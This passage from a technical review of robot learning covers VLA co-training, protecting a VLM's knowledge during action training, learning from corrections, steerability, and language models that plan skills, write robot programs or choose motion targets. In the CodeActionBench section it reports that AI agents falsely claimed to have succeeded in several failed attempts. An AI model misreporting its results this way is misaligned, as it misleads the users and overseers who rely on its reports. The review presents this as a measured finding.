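A small contribution from image-text data seems to be enough to preserve the base model's knowledge. While training NEO-VLA on robot data, Fan and colleagues added image-text data on every other step and gave its loss a weight of 0.1. The Meituan team used the same weight. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that a VLA pretrained on both robot and image-text data matched its base VLM on several general benchmarks.

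The largest study of which data to mix into training is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The team trained 89 VLA policies on 523 hours of demonstrations from their own robots and simulator, plus various kinds of extra data, and tested them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. The simulated tests covered 13 tasks from the training data and eight new ones, in familiar scenes and in scenes with different lighting, textures and camera settings. On a real two-armed robot, the team tested whether the policies followed instructions that used new wording or named new objects.

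Some policies were trained in two phases, first on the extra data alone and then on the target robot, with or without the extra data.

| Extra data | Effect on new tasks, altered scenes and following instructions | Most useful in |
|---|---|---|
| General image-text data | Improved all three | Both phases |
| Written descriptions of human videos | Improved all three | Both phases |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own demonstrations | Improved all three | First phase |
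| Demonstrations by other robots | Improved all three | First phase |
| Latent actions extracted from video | Helped only when robot data was scarce | First phase |
| FAST action tokens | No overall gain, and worse on new tasks | Neither |
| Learned action tokens | No significant gain | Neither |

Lin and colleagues suggest that image-text data and human videos remain useful in the second phase because they show objects that the robot data lacks. Descriptions of the robot's own demonstrations add nothing new by then, since the model is already training on the same movements.

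None of the extra data made a significant difference on trained tasks in familiar scenes, so a team that tested only under those conditions would conclude that co-training (training on the extra data alongside the robot data) did not help.

The gains added up when the team combined the four helpful kinds of data. The combined policy succeeded in 72.6% of trials on new simulated tasks, and on the real instruction tests it completed 69.4% of the task on average. The paper reports these as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over training on robot actions alone, but doesn't specify whether they are percentage points or relative gains. They are large either way, with baselines of 36.2% and 24.1% if they are points, or 53.2% and 47.8% if they are relative.

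Co-training also made later fine-tuning more effective. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations for each of three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag, the co-trained policy completed 90.2% of the work on average. The paper reports this as 22.8% higher than the result for a policy pretrained only on the robot data, which often failed at precise steps such as fitting a cap onto a bottle.

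### Shielding or freezing the VLM

Image-text data counteracts the damage that action training does to the VLM. Another approach is to prevent some of that damage.

An action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors carry little useful information about how the VLM should change. If training passes these errors back into the VLM, they alter its weights anyway. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, blame this for slow training and for robots that follow instructions poorly. When they told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

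Their remedy, *knowledge insulation*, is the training method behind π0.6. It blocks the training signal from the expert back to the VLM. If θ stands for the VLM's weights and φ for the expert's, the combined loss is

L = L_tokens(θ) + α · L_flow(φ, sg(θ))

where α sets the balance between the two terms and sg ("stop gradient") tells the training software to treat θ as a constant. The flow-matching loss therefore changes only the expert, while the VLM trains on FAST tokens and on image-text data that preserves its language.

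This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that FAST tokens do not help. A likely explanation is that the flow-matching loss already trains the VLM in their policies, so the tokens only add a second training signal. With knowledge insulation, the VLM learns about movement only from the tokens. The amount of data may also matter. In Lin and colleagues' tests, FAST training worked significantly better when they added other robots' demonstrations, and they acknowledge that it could help with much larger datasets.

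The simplest protection is to freeze the VLM, but a frozen VLM cannot adapt to robot control. Driess and colleagues got a success rate of 0% this way. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) compares several options on RoboTwin. With the VLM frozen, the success rate on new tasks was 38%. Training all the weights raised it to 93%, but the success rate on old tasks was only 16.6%. LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, gave 87% on new tasks and 28% on old ones.

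NEO-VLA's high LIBERO scores with a frozen backbone are an exception, but they say little about whether freezing would work in less familiar scenes.

The evidence on whether VLAs retain old tasks is also mixed. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that VLAs retain earlier tasks well when they learn new ones in succession. A robot could still do this well and lose the VLM's language ability, or the reverse.

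If a VLA has already lost what its base model knew, a method from Aissi and colleagues can restore some of it by combining the two models' weights, without retraining either. They subtract the VLM's weights from the VLA's in each layer to isolate what robot training changed. A standard matrix decomposition splits that change into separate directions, and a short optimisation sets how much of each to keep. For π0.5, this raised the VQAv2 score from 8.2% to 48.7%, while success on three groups of LIBERO tasks stayed between 88% and 93%. By contrast, averaging the weights of the VLM and π0-FAST in equal parts produced a model that failed every task. The team used LIBERO data to choose what to keep, so the LIBERO results may overstate how well the method works. They also tested it on kitchen tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa.

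### Learning from corrections and failed attempts

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so a robot trained only on examples of people placing cups neatly learns little about what to do after knocking one over. In the Meituan team's tests, after training on successful demonstrations alone, neither MR0 nor π0.5 folded a garment within the time limit in any of 30 trials.

One solution is to have a person watch the robot, take over when it gets stuck or makes a mistake, fix the problem and hand back control. *Human-gated DAgger* adds only these corrections to the training data. They show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, and they substantially improved both MR0 and π0.5.

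But corrections do little for a robot that is merely slow or clumsy. Physical Intelligence therefore developed RECAP, the training method described in *π*0.6*, which also uses the robot's unassisted attempts. People label each attempt as a success or failure. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from camera images how many commands remain until the task is done. It outputs this count as a negative number, or a very low value when it predicts failure.

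RECAP then calculates the *advantage* of each stretch of movement, which measures whether it went better or worse than expected. In simplified form, if V is the predicted value and each command costs one point, the advantage of N commands is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that 600 commands remain, so V(before) is −600. The robot executes 50 commands and grasps a cup cleanly, and the prediction improves to −530. The advantage is −50 − 530 + 600 = 20, so the robot is now expected to finish 20 commands sooner than first predicted. If the cup had slipped and the prediction had fallen to −700, the advantage would have been −150.

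The VLA trains on both good and bad movements, each with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Human corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot works on its own, the software supplies the positive label to steer the VLA towards the better movements. After each round of attempts, the developers restart from the pretrained model and train on all the data so far, because repeatedly training the latest version could make it drift.

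On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. The method still needs people to judge attempts and step in.

The Meituan team's *Rollback* gets more information from each mistake. When the robot is about to fail, the operator pauses it, picks an earlier moment, and sends the arm back there by retracing its recorded actions. The operator then does that part of the task correctly. This produces a bad and a good movement from the same starting point, and no value function is needed to tell them apart. If the scene cannot be restored, for example because a cup has broken, the operator records an ordinary correction.

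The policy learns to produce both kinds of movement, and the software combines them at run time:

a = a_bad + 1.25 × (a_good − a_bad)

If the bad prediction moves the gripper 2 cm and the good one moves it 6 cm, the command is 2 + 1.25 × (6 − 2) = 7 cm, which is 1 cm past the good prediction.

The team tested this on picking up an Ethernet cable, passing it from one arm to the other and plugging it in. All the methods used the same 200 demonstrations and 450 Rollback episodes. In 30 trials each, training on the pairs gave 70% success and the team's version of RECAP gave 60%, a difference of only three successes.

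The gap in progress scores is clearer, at 0.90 for the paired method against 0.67 for RECAP. This suggests that failed trials with the paired method had usually completed the grasp and handover and missed only the final insertion, while RECAP's failures mostly came earlier. The team also changed RECAP from the original by leaving failed attempts out of the policy's training, which they found worked better in their setting.

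### How narrow fine-tuning costs steerability

*Steerability* is how reliably a VLA changes its behaviour when its instruction changes. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can destroy it. If every demonstration comes with the instruction to move the right-hand cup, the network can predict the correct action without using the words, and training does not penalise it for ignoring them. The robot may then reach for the right-hand cup even when someone asks for the left one, and a planner that spots the mistake cannot correct it by rewording the instruction.

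In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) called this *lock-in* and measured it with π0.5. They fine-tuned the model on 80 to 100 demonstrations of one task, then changed the object or the location in the instruction. RETAIN, an existing remedy that averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, succeeded in only 12 of 140 trials with new instructions. This fits the poor results Aissi and colleagues had with simple averaging.

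Their own method, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to the vision encoder by adding a term to the loss:

L = L_actions + λ‖θ_v − θ_v,pre‖²

Here θ_v is the encoder's current weights, θ_v,pre is its weights before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lets the encoder adapt to the new task while keeping its weights close to their earlier values. This worked better than freezing the encoder completely.

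The second part works while the robot is running. At each flow-matching step, the network predicts a velocity for the new instruction and another for the instruction used in fine-tuning. The software exaggerates the difference between them, much as Rollback training does with good and bad movements:

v = v_old + w(v_new − v_old)

When w is greater than 1, the movement shifts further away from the habit that fine-tuning created.

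DeLock succeeded in 106 of the 140 trials. With the penalty but not the second part, the robot still succeeded in 15 to 18 of 20 trials on each task whose instruction named a different object, but it never succeeded on the four tasks that required a different location. With both parts, it succeeded in 11 to 14 of 20 trials on each of those four tasks.

DeLock's result is still modest. It moved the correct cup 14 times out of 20, compared with 11 out of 20 for π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 trained on a much larger collection of data. Huang and colleagues describe π0.5-DROID's behaviour as random switching between the two cups. DeLock also has to compute every velocity twice, and it needs the instruction the robot was fine-tuned on as an input.

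Poor steerability can also begin before fine-tuning. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the labels in robot datasets are too short and uniform. A recording labelled "put the carrot in the pot" also shows the robot reaching, moving left and closing its gripper, but the label doesn't name those smaller actions.

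The team used other AI models to find the objects, track the gripper and split each recording into steps. This turned about 38,000 labels in the Bridge collection into nearly two million commands. Some describe a step ("reach for the carrot") or a simple motion ("move left"), and others give pixel coordinates for an object or for the gripper's path. During training, the team replaced the original label with a command chosen at random from those that fit the current moment.

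The team tested the resulting policy by having a person watch the robot and give it commands at least two seconds apart. When the person could use every type of command, the robot succeeded on nearly all tasks, including ones with unfamiliar objects. Each new type used alone also worked better than the original task labels. Pointing to a location helped most when the policy did not know an object's name, and commands for simple motions helped most when the task depended on where things were.

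Because a person chose the commands, the experiment shows what the policy can do under good direction. A language model may direct it less well. Relabelling also cannot add movements that nobody recorded. If every demonstration uses the right-hand cup, relabelling can teach the robot what "move right" means, but the robot still has no example of reaching for the left-hand cup.

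## Having a language model choose skills or write the robot's program

In Chen, Bhatia and colleagues' tests of steerable policies, a person chose the robot's commands. In a plan-and-act system, a language model chooses them. In the simplest version, the model picks one skill at a time from a list of those the robot already has. In a freer version, the model writes a program that calls the robot's functions. In 2026, several groups had models write the functions too.

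### Picking the next skill from a list

Ahn and colleagues built SayCan for a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. Every skill on its list comes with a short description ("pick up the sponge"), a policy that performs it, and an estimate of how likely it is to work at that moment. Let i be the instruction, s the current situation and ℓ a skill's description. At each step, SayCan runs the skill with the highest value of

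p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

The language model supplies the left-hand factor by scoring how probable each description on the list is as the next line of the plan, rather than composing its own answer. A value function supplies the right-hand factor. Multiplying the two assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score.

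The team trained the value function by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The reward was 1 if the skill succeeded by the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward was the probability of success. The policies that moved the robot were trained by imitation learning, which gave higher success rates. The value function therefore estimated the probability of success for a different policy from the one the robot used.

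On the counter with four cups, imagine that a clean white cup stands inside the dirty blue one. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model's score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the blue cup in the sink | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Put the white cup on the shelf | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Open the drawer | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Putting the dirty blue cup in the sink sounds most sensible, but the white cup blocks the grasp, so that skill does not get the highest product. Opening the drawer would almost certainly work but would not help with the task. The robot shelves the white cup, and the software adds that step to the prompt and scores the skills again. With the blue cup clear, the sink skill's chance of success might rise to 0.85 and its product to 0.51. The loop ends when "done" scores highest. Ahn and colleagues show a similar real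 case, in which the language model scored "pick up the sponge" highest, but the robot could not yet do that, so "find a sponge" was chosen.

The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions, and three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil each instruction and whether the robot actually fulfilled it. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, planning succeeded 84% of the time and execution 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning success therefore fell by three percentage points and execution success by 14, which suggests that the new room affected how well the robot performed its skills much more than how well SayCan chose them. The gap between planning and execution was widest for the 21 requests involving drawers, where SayCan planned correctly every time but the robot succeeded in a third.

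Without the value function, the planning success rate in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions where the right step depended on how much of the task the robot had already done. The language model caused 65% of the remaining errors, often by stopping after the robot had fetched one of two objects. Replacing PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, with the older FLAN lowered the success rate to 70% for planning and 61% for execution.

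SayCan adds each chosen skill to the prompt as though it had worked. If the gripper drops the cup on the way to the sink, the model is not told, and only the next set of success estimates might indicate that something went wrong. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added feedback to the prompt as text. A success detector reports whether the last skill worked, and an object recogniser lists what is in the scene. The model can also ask a person questions. When someone told the robot that a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

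In a kitchen like SayCan's, Huang and colleagues ran 120 evaluations, and in some of them a person interfered to make skills fail. SayCan alone succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% when it was given success reports and 60.4% when it was given both success and object reports. People supplied the object reports, so 48.7% is the fairer figure for a robot on its own. In tests on a real tabletop, with automatic detectors and only ten runs per task, a planner that recognised the objects only once, at the start, finished 20% of its tasks. Adding either kind of report raised this to 40 to 45%, and adding both raised it to 90%.

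Feedback can also introduce errors. When the detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot repeats a step it has already done, and when it wrongly reports success, the planner moves on even though the robot does not have the cup. The language model also sometimes ignored the reports and chose skills for objects that were not there. Feedback does not add new skills, so even a good planner is limited to what the existing skills can do.

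### Writing a program instead

SayCan can handle a request to move a can "a bit to the right" only if someone has trained a skill for it. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead has the language model write a short Python program. The prompt shows the available functions and a few example instructions, each written as a comment above the code that carries it out. The new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model writes the code for it.

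Some of the functions handle perception. One takes an object's name and uses an object detector to return its position. Others move the robot, for example by picking up one object and putting it on another. The model's code connects these functions with arithmetic, conditions and loops. For "a bit to the right", the code added 10 cm to the object's position. When asked to keep moving a block to the right while it was left of a bowl, the model wrote a loop that checked the positions after every 5 cm, although the prompt contained no example of such a loop.

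For the four cups, a program might look like this, with comments on the lines where it can fail:

```python
cups = detect("cup")          # may miss a cup or return a bowl
for cup in cups:
    if is_dirty(cup):         # nobody supplied this function
        spot = free_spot("sink")
    else:
        spot = free_spot("shelf")
    grasp(cup)                # the cup may stick, slip or tip over
    place(cup, spot)          # runs even if the grasp failed
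```

A wrong detection produces no error message. If the detector mistakes a sugar bowl for a cup, the program still runs and puts the bowl on the shelf. The program also locates all the cups before moving any of them, so if the arm bumps another cup, that cup's stored position is out of date.

The missing function would stop an ordinary program. Liang and colleagues use software that searches the generated code for undefined functions and prompts the model to write them, then searches the new code, until every function is defined. This works well for geometry, such as computing an object's area from its outline. But for `is_dirty`, the model might write a test for brown pixels, and the robot would then put a clean cup with a brown pattern in the sink.

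Contact between the gripper and an object is the hardest thing to foresee when writing the program. For example, dried coffee may stick the cup to the counter, so that the fingers slide off and `place` moves the empty gripper to the sink. A line of code that checks the grip would catch this, but someone has to think of it beforehand, and every other unexpected failure needs its own check.

Before running a program, Liang and colleagues' software rejects code that contains import statements, names that begin with two underscores, or calls to Python's `exec` and `eval`. These rules keep the generated code away from the rest of the computer, but they don't check where the arm goes.

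Programs like this one still need functions for grasping and placing. Alternatively, the model can describe what makes a movement good and let an optimiser, a program that searches for the best solution to a stated problem, find the movement. In *VoxPoser* (2023), the language model composes three-dimensional value maps of the workspace. Each small cube of space gets a score, which might be good near the shelf and bad near a wine glass, and a motion planner looks for a path through the cubes with good scores.

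In *ReKep* (2024), the model writes constraints on keypoints, which are points on objects such as the rim of a cup or the tip of a spout. It divides the task into stages. Sub-goal constraints have to hold at the end of a stage and path constraints throughout it, and an optimiser then finds gripper movements that satisfy them. To carry a cup with some tea left in it, the model might require two opposite points on the rim, at heights z₁ and z₂ in centimetres, to stay within 1 cm of each other:

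|z₁ − z₂| − 1 ≤ 0

At heights of 31.0 and 31.6, the left side is −0.4 and the constraint holds. At 31.0 and 33.4, it is 1.4, which violates the constraint, so the optimiser has to find a more level pose. A sub-goal constraint could then require the base of the cup to end within 2 cm of a free spot on the shelf. The model doesn't have to compute joint angles or a path, but it does have to write constraints for everything that matters. If it omits the one that keeps the cup level, the optimiser could tip the cup and spill the tea.

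### Taking away the ready-made functions

Interest in robot programs returned in 2026, after coding agents became good enough to write, run and debug software over many steps. Fu and colleagues compared high-level and low-level functions on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and handing an object from one arm to the other. They ran 100 trials of each task per setting.

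In the easiest setting, the models got high-level functions and the true positions of all objects. The second setting replaced the true positions with estimates that perception software made from camera images. The third also replaced the high-level functions with the components inside them, such as an image segmenter and an inverse-kinematics solver, and the hardest also removed the usage examples from the documentation. Success rates fell at every step, partly because more programs crashed, but programs that ran without errors also failed more often.

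For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs using the same functions. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that in the hardest setting. The comparison favours the people because they could test and debug their programs until they worked, while each model had one attempt.

Feedback between attempts made up for much of the loss. With it, the models did better on low-level functions than they had on high-level ones with a single attempt. Sending the camera image back to the model after each program gave worse results than sending only the program's printed output. The best results came from having a separate VLM describe in words what had changed in the image. Fu and colleagues suspect that the images didn't help because models get little training on code and pictures of physical work together.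 The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle images better.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes more of the agent's tools. Its 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot provide no depth camera, object detector, grasp planner or ready-made skills. To locate a cup, an agent has to choose points on it in ordinary colour images, and the supplied functions only do the geometry. The agent also chooses the grasp, writes the program, reads the result and decides when the job is finished. The benchmark still supplies inverse kinematics and motion planning.

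Nine combinations of a model and the software around it each made three attempts at each of 25 tasks. Their success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate and solved 22 tasks at least once. Two combinations using Claude Opus 5 came next, at 49.3% and 45.3%, and no other model exceeded 20.0%. Every attempt at a task starts from the same arrangement of objects, so these rates measure how consistently an agent handles one scene and are weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

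Lyu and colleagues also classified the 491 failed attempts by where they went wrong. In 280 of them, the records do not confirm that the gripper reached the right place. In 77, the gripper got there but never clearly had control of the object, and in 122, the agent did not complete a required step or undid it afterwards. However, 12 of the 20 failures by Astra, the best agent, came after the gripper had arrived, so Astra had more trouble handling objects than finding them.

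The benchmark did not show agents whether they had succeeded, so they had to judge for themselves. Astra wrongly reported success in three of its 20 failed attempts, and Opus 5, in the better of its two combinations, did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts. A robot that wrongly reports that it has finished a task may be worse for the user than one that reports that it is stuck.

### Revising the program while the robot works

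Fu and colleagues' programs ran to the end before the model could change anything. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested letting the model revise its program during a run. GPT-5.5 wrote a control function that ran at every step of a simulation. In one version, it wrote the function once for all 500 steps. In the other, it received new images every 50 steps and rewrote the function. Across 57 tasks with one attempt each, the success rate was 3.5% with a single program and 35.1% with rewriting. The simulator supplied the objects' exact positions in both versions, so better localisation cannot explain the difference. In the paper's logs, the rewritten code recovered from 27.3% of failed grasps.

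In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose coding agent to control real robot arms. The agent has functions for taking pictures, reading the arm's state, moving the gripper to a pose and opening or closing it. It writes all the other code during the trial. It runs a program to locate a part, computes a target, sends the arm there, checks the result and changes the code.

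In one trial, the agent had to assemble eight parts into four pairs, and a tube fell over whenever the gripper released it. The agent changed its program to pick the tube up at a tilt of 15 degrees and lower it upright, then pulled the gripper back to check that the tube stood. For the insertion, the agent enlarged a camera image to inspect the alignment and lowered the pin a little at a time. The run took 48.6 minutes, and the arm moved for less than a quarter of that time.

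With GPT-6 Astra as the agent, the robot succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations. It turned six dice to show a requested number in all ten trials, threw an object at a target in nine of ten, and assembled the four pairs in eight of ten. Its lowest success rate was three of five, for folding a towel with both arms at once. The agent could also save notes, grasp settings and programs for later trials. After four rounds of notes, the robot built a pyramid of blocks in 17.8% less time than without them.

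The same team compared their agent with ASPIRE, a system in which an agent debugs a program over many practice runs and then freezes it. ASPIRE practised in simulation and then on the real arm. All the programs came from Astra.

| Task | ASPIRE's program in simulation | ASPIRE's frozen program on the real arm | Agent revising as it goes, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
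| Assemble four pairs | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A program that works perfectly in simulation can evidently be nearly useless on a real robot. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the program's fixed structure, which leaves little room to adjust when objects are in new places or movements turn out differently. They adapted ASPIRE to their robot themselves, and its developers might have got better results. Still, Astra wrote the code in every column, so differences in coding ability do not explain the results.

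### One agent writes the tools and another chooses among them

Revising code mid-task and specifying every gripper movement both take a lot of reasoning. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, split the work between two agents in a system called URAI. A programming agent writes tools before the test. An execution agent then picks one tool, waits for the motion to finish, looks at the scene and picks again. SayCan uses the same loop, but in URAI an agent writes the skills as code, and the execution agent also fills in their settings.

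The collection has 13 tools, including pick-and-place, pour, push-button, sweep, insert and stow. To call pick-and-place, the execution agent selects pixels in a camera image to show what to pick up and where to put it. The software converts a pixel to a point in the room by

p = R(D · K⁻¹u) + t

Here u is the pixel, K⁻¹ turns it into a direction from the camera, D is the measured depth, and R and t are the camera's orientation and position. If the focal length is 500 pixels and a cup's handle appears 100 pixels right of the image centre at a depth of 0.8 m, the handle is 0.8 × 100 / 500 = 0.16 m right of the camera's axis.

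The tool plans the approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat before the arm moves. If any stage is impossible, it rejects the call and returns the reason. The gripper opens only once the arm has reached the placement pose, except in a throwing motion, when it opens at a set point along the path. After the arm moves, the software rejects pixels from earlier images, so the agent needs a new image after each movement. The reply to a call lists the stages completed but does not indicate whether the task is done.

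Ge and colleagues tested four execution agents (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) on five RoboDojo tasks, with five episodes per task. Each agent attempted the tasks both with the URAI tools and by commanding gripper positions directly. The success rate was 53.0% with the tools and 18.0% without them, and all four agents did better with the tools.

The team also had two of the agents, Astra and Opus 5.5, write a complete program in advance using the same tools. Before writing, an agent could look at the scene, measure depths and get plans from the tools without moving the robot. The program then ran without the model. These programs succeeded in 24% of episodes, compared with 56% when the same two agents decided what to do next after each call. The table gives the number of successes behind all four percentages.

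| Task | Direct gripper commands, four agents | URAI, four agents | Program in advance, two agents | URAI, same two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 2 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fold clothes | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Swap two blocks | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
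| Stack three blocks | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 18 of 100 | 53 of 100 | 12 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The block-swapping task accounts for more than half of the gain over direct commands. In this task, the robot exchanges two blocks by way of an empty mat and presses a button after each move. Ge and colleagues caution that their tools for it combine placing a block on a mat with pressing the button, so the agents had more suitable tools as well as longer ones. Without this task, the result is 42.5% with the tools and 22.5% with direct commands. Ge and colleagues also repaired a fault in the simulated button that had made success impossible, and used the repaired version in every condition.

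The result for pouring balls calls for similar caution. The general pouring tool did not do well enough in a first round, so the programming agent wrote one specifically for this task, using other scene layouts for practice. The two tasks with the most specialised tools account for 30 of URAI's 35 extra successes over direct commands. On the other three tasks, URAI succeeded in 23 of 60 episodes and direct commands in 18, which is only weak evidence of an advantage.

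The comparison with programs written in advance is cleaner, because both sides have the same tools. In 17 of the 50 matched episodes, only the agent that decided after each call succeeded, and the reverse happened in one. Without the block swap, the agent still succeeded in 19 of 40 episodes and the programs in 11. Besides timing, the two sides differed in how well they could use pictures. The programs could take new ones but had no model to interpret them, so the pictures were of limited use. A program that could call an object detector, as Liang and colleagues' could, might have closed part of the gap.

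Each task has five episodes, so a single success changes an agent's score on that task by 20 percentage points. The team acknowledges that the data cannot establish differences on individual tasks.

People using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 simulated episodes, so the tools can do considerably more than the agents achieved with them. In clothes folding, for example, most failed attempts by Astra and Opus 5.5 began when the agent picked a pixel at the very tip of a sleeve. The tool worked correctly, but the fingers closed on nothing because there was no fabric to pinch at that point.

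On a real two-armed robot, with Astra choosing the tools, URAI assembled hot dogs and poured blocks from a cup in all ten trials of each task, folded a shirt in eight of ten, and tossed blocks into a bowl in seven of ten. It also unscrewed a bottle cap in all three trials and lost none of its three games of tic-tac-toe against a person. A game took 5.0 minutes on average, compared with 13.6 minutes in another group's published runs, where the same model chose smaller steps. Those runs used a different robot, so the hardware may explain part of the speed-up.

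### How much of the work the functions hide

The standing objection to robot programs is that people do the difficult part when they write the functions. Fu and colleagues raise it against the early systems, giving `stack_objs_in_order()` as an example of a function that makes a task much easier. The example is awkward because the model writes that function itself in Liang and colleagues' paper. But the function only calls `put_first_on_second()` in a loop, and `put_first_on_second()` is a ready-made pick-and-place function that does all the seeing and grasping. A high score may therefore reflect the pick-and-place function as much as the model.

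Agents now write these functions, as with URAI's tools. In *CaAP* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviews each simulated trial and saves what was useful, either as a written lesson or as a reusable function. Even a failed trial can provide something to save, for instance if the robot grasped the object well but then dropped it in the wrong place. After 15 trials of a task, the agent had saved between five and six functions on average.

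To measure how much the saved material helped, Huang and colleagues had the model write one program per task on a harder variant of the LIBERO benchmark and run it unchanged from ten different starting positions. The success rate was 11.0% with no saved material, 31.3% with the functions, and 44.0% with both the functions and the lessons. They also quote ASPIRE's best published result on this benchmark, 98.9%, which it reached after about 176 practice runs per task with Claude Opus 5.5 writing the code.

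So agents can do much of the work that people used to do, but people are still involved. In URAI, one author guided the programming agent through seven revisions of the tool for folding clothes, and the team did not record how much time or how many tokens tool-writing took. The agents' functions also rely on lower-level components that the agents did not write. CaAP's agent can call trained networks that outline or point to a named object, and it has an inverse-kinematics solver. CodeActionBench removes the networks but keeps the solver, and only one agent in nine succeeded in more than half of its attempts there.

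Practice also takes time and money. A simulator resets itself after every failed run, but on a real bench someone has to put the blocks back. When Jia and colleagues included ASPIRE's preparation, the pyramid program took 281 minutes and cost $78 for its one success in ten trials. Their own agent, which had no practice, took about 22 minutes and cost $12 per pyramid, but it needs that time and money again for each new one.

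## Letting a general-purpose model choose each motion target

Between movements, Jia and colleagues' agent wrote code that computed many of the gripper's targets. In direct control, the model chooses each target itself. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested three language models this way on RoboDojo's simulated tasks and compared them with the 40 trained policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

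### One pose at a time

Each episode begins with two fixed messages. The first describes the robot, including the directions of the axes, the height of the table and the reach of the arms. It also gives general advice, such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. The second contains the instruction and a "task recipe" from the benchmark's wiki, which describes the task and how the benchmark scores each stage.

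The model then receives the three camera images, the poses of both grippers, the joint angles and the number of simulation steps left. It gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it has to judge from ordinary colour images how far away a cup is. It must reply with one of two function calls. `give_up` ends the episode, and `move_eef` moves the end effector. To bring the right gripper over the blue cup, the model might send:

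```
move_eef({"targets": {"right_x": 0.21, "right_y": -0.30, "right_z": 0.95},
          "note": "Move above the rim of the blue cup"})
```

The model can set any of 14 numbers, seven per gripper, with distances in metres. Any numbers it leaves out keep their current values. If it sets numbers for both arms, the arms move together.

If the planning software finds no joint path to the pose, the arm stays still and the model receives an error message. Otherwise the arm moves, the gripper opens or closes if the call included a gripper command, and the next observation includes the remaining error, for example 20 millimetres. The model keeps all earlier text in its context, but only the images from the last two observations. Besides the limit of 100 calls, the benchmark limits the number of simulation steps, and a long reach uses more steps than a small correction.

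The team also disturbed this loop in eight scenes where GPT-6 Astra had already succeeded in picking up a named object. When they reversed the sign of every coordinate, it still succeeded in four. In one of these, the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table after four calls, and the model noted that it had confused forward with backward. Later it noted that the fingers had stopped against the scissors instead of closing fully. It lifted the scissors a few millimetres to test the grip and finished on the 19th call. The limits in the function's description had also changed sign, which may have helped the model detect the reversal. When the software displaced every movement by 10 cm on average, Astra succeeded in three of the eight scenes.

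The model chooses each target pose, and the software only finds the joint angles for it. The controller is not a VLA, because its model was not fine-tuned to produce robot actions. It is also not a planner over ready-made skills, because a skill such as "put the blue cup in the sink" finds the cup and works out the grasp, while this software has no information about the cup. Zhang and colleagues left out pick and place functions because these would have solved part of the task outside the model.

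### Good at instructions, poor at precision

Astra completed 472 of 2,100 trials (22.48%), compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best public policy. With the same interface as Astra, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88% of 2,100 trials, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of 420. The interface alone therefore does not explain Astra's result, and most language models at the time could not control a robot this way.

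The table gives success rates in percent for RoboDojo's five task groups. The last column shows the highest rate any of the 40 public policies achieved in each group.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
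| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |

Astra's overall lead depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%.

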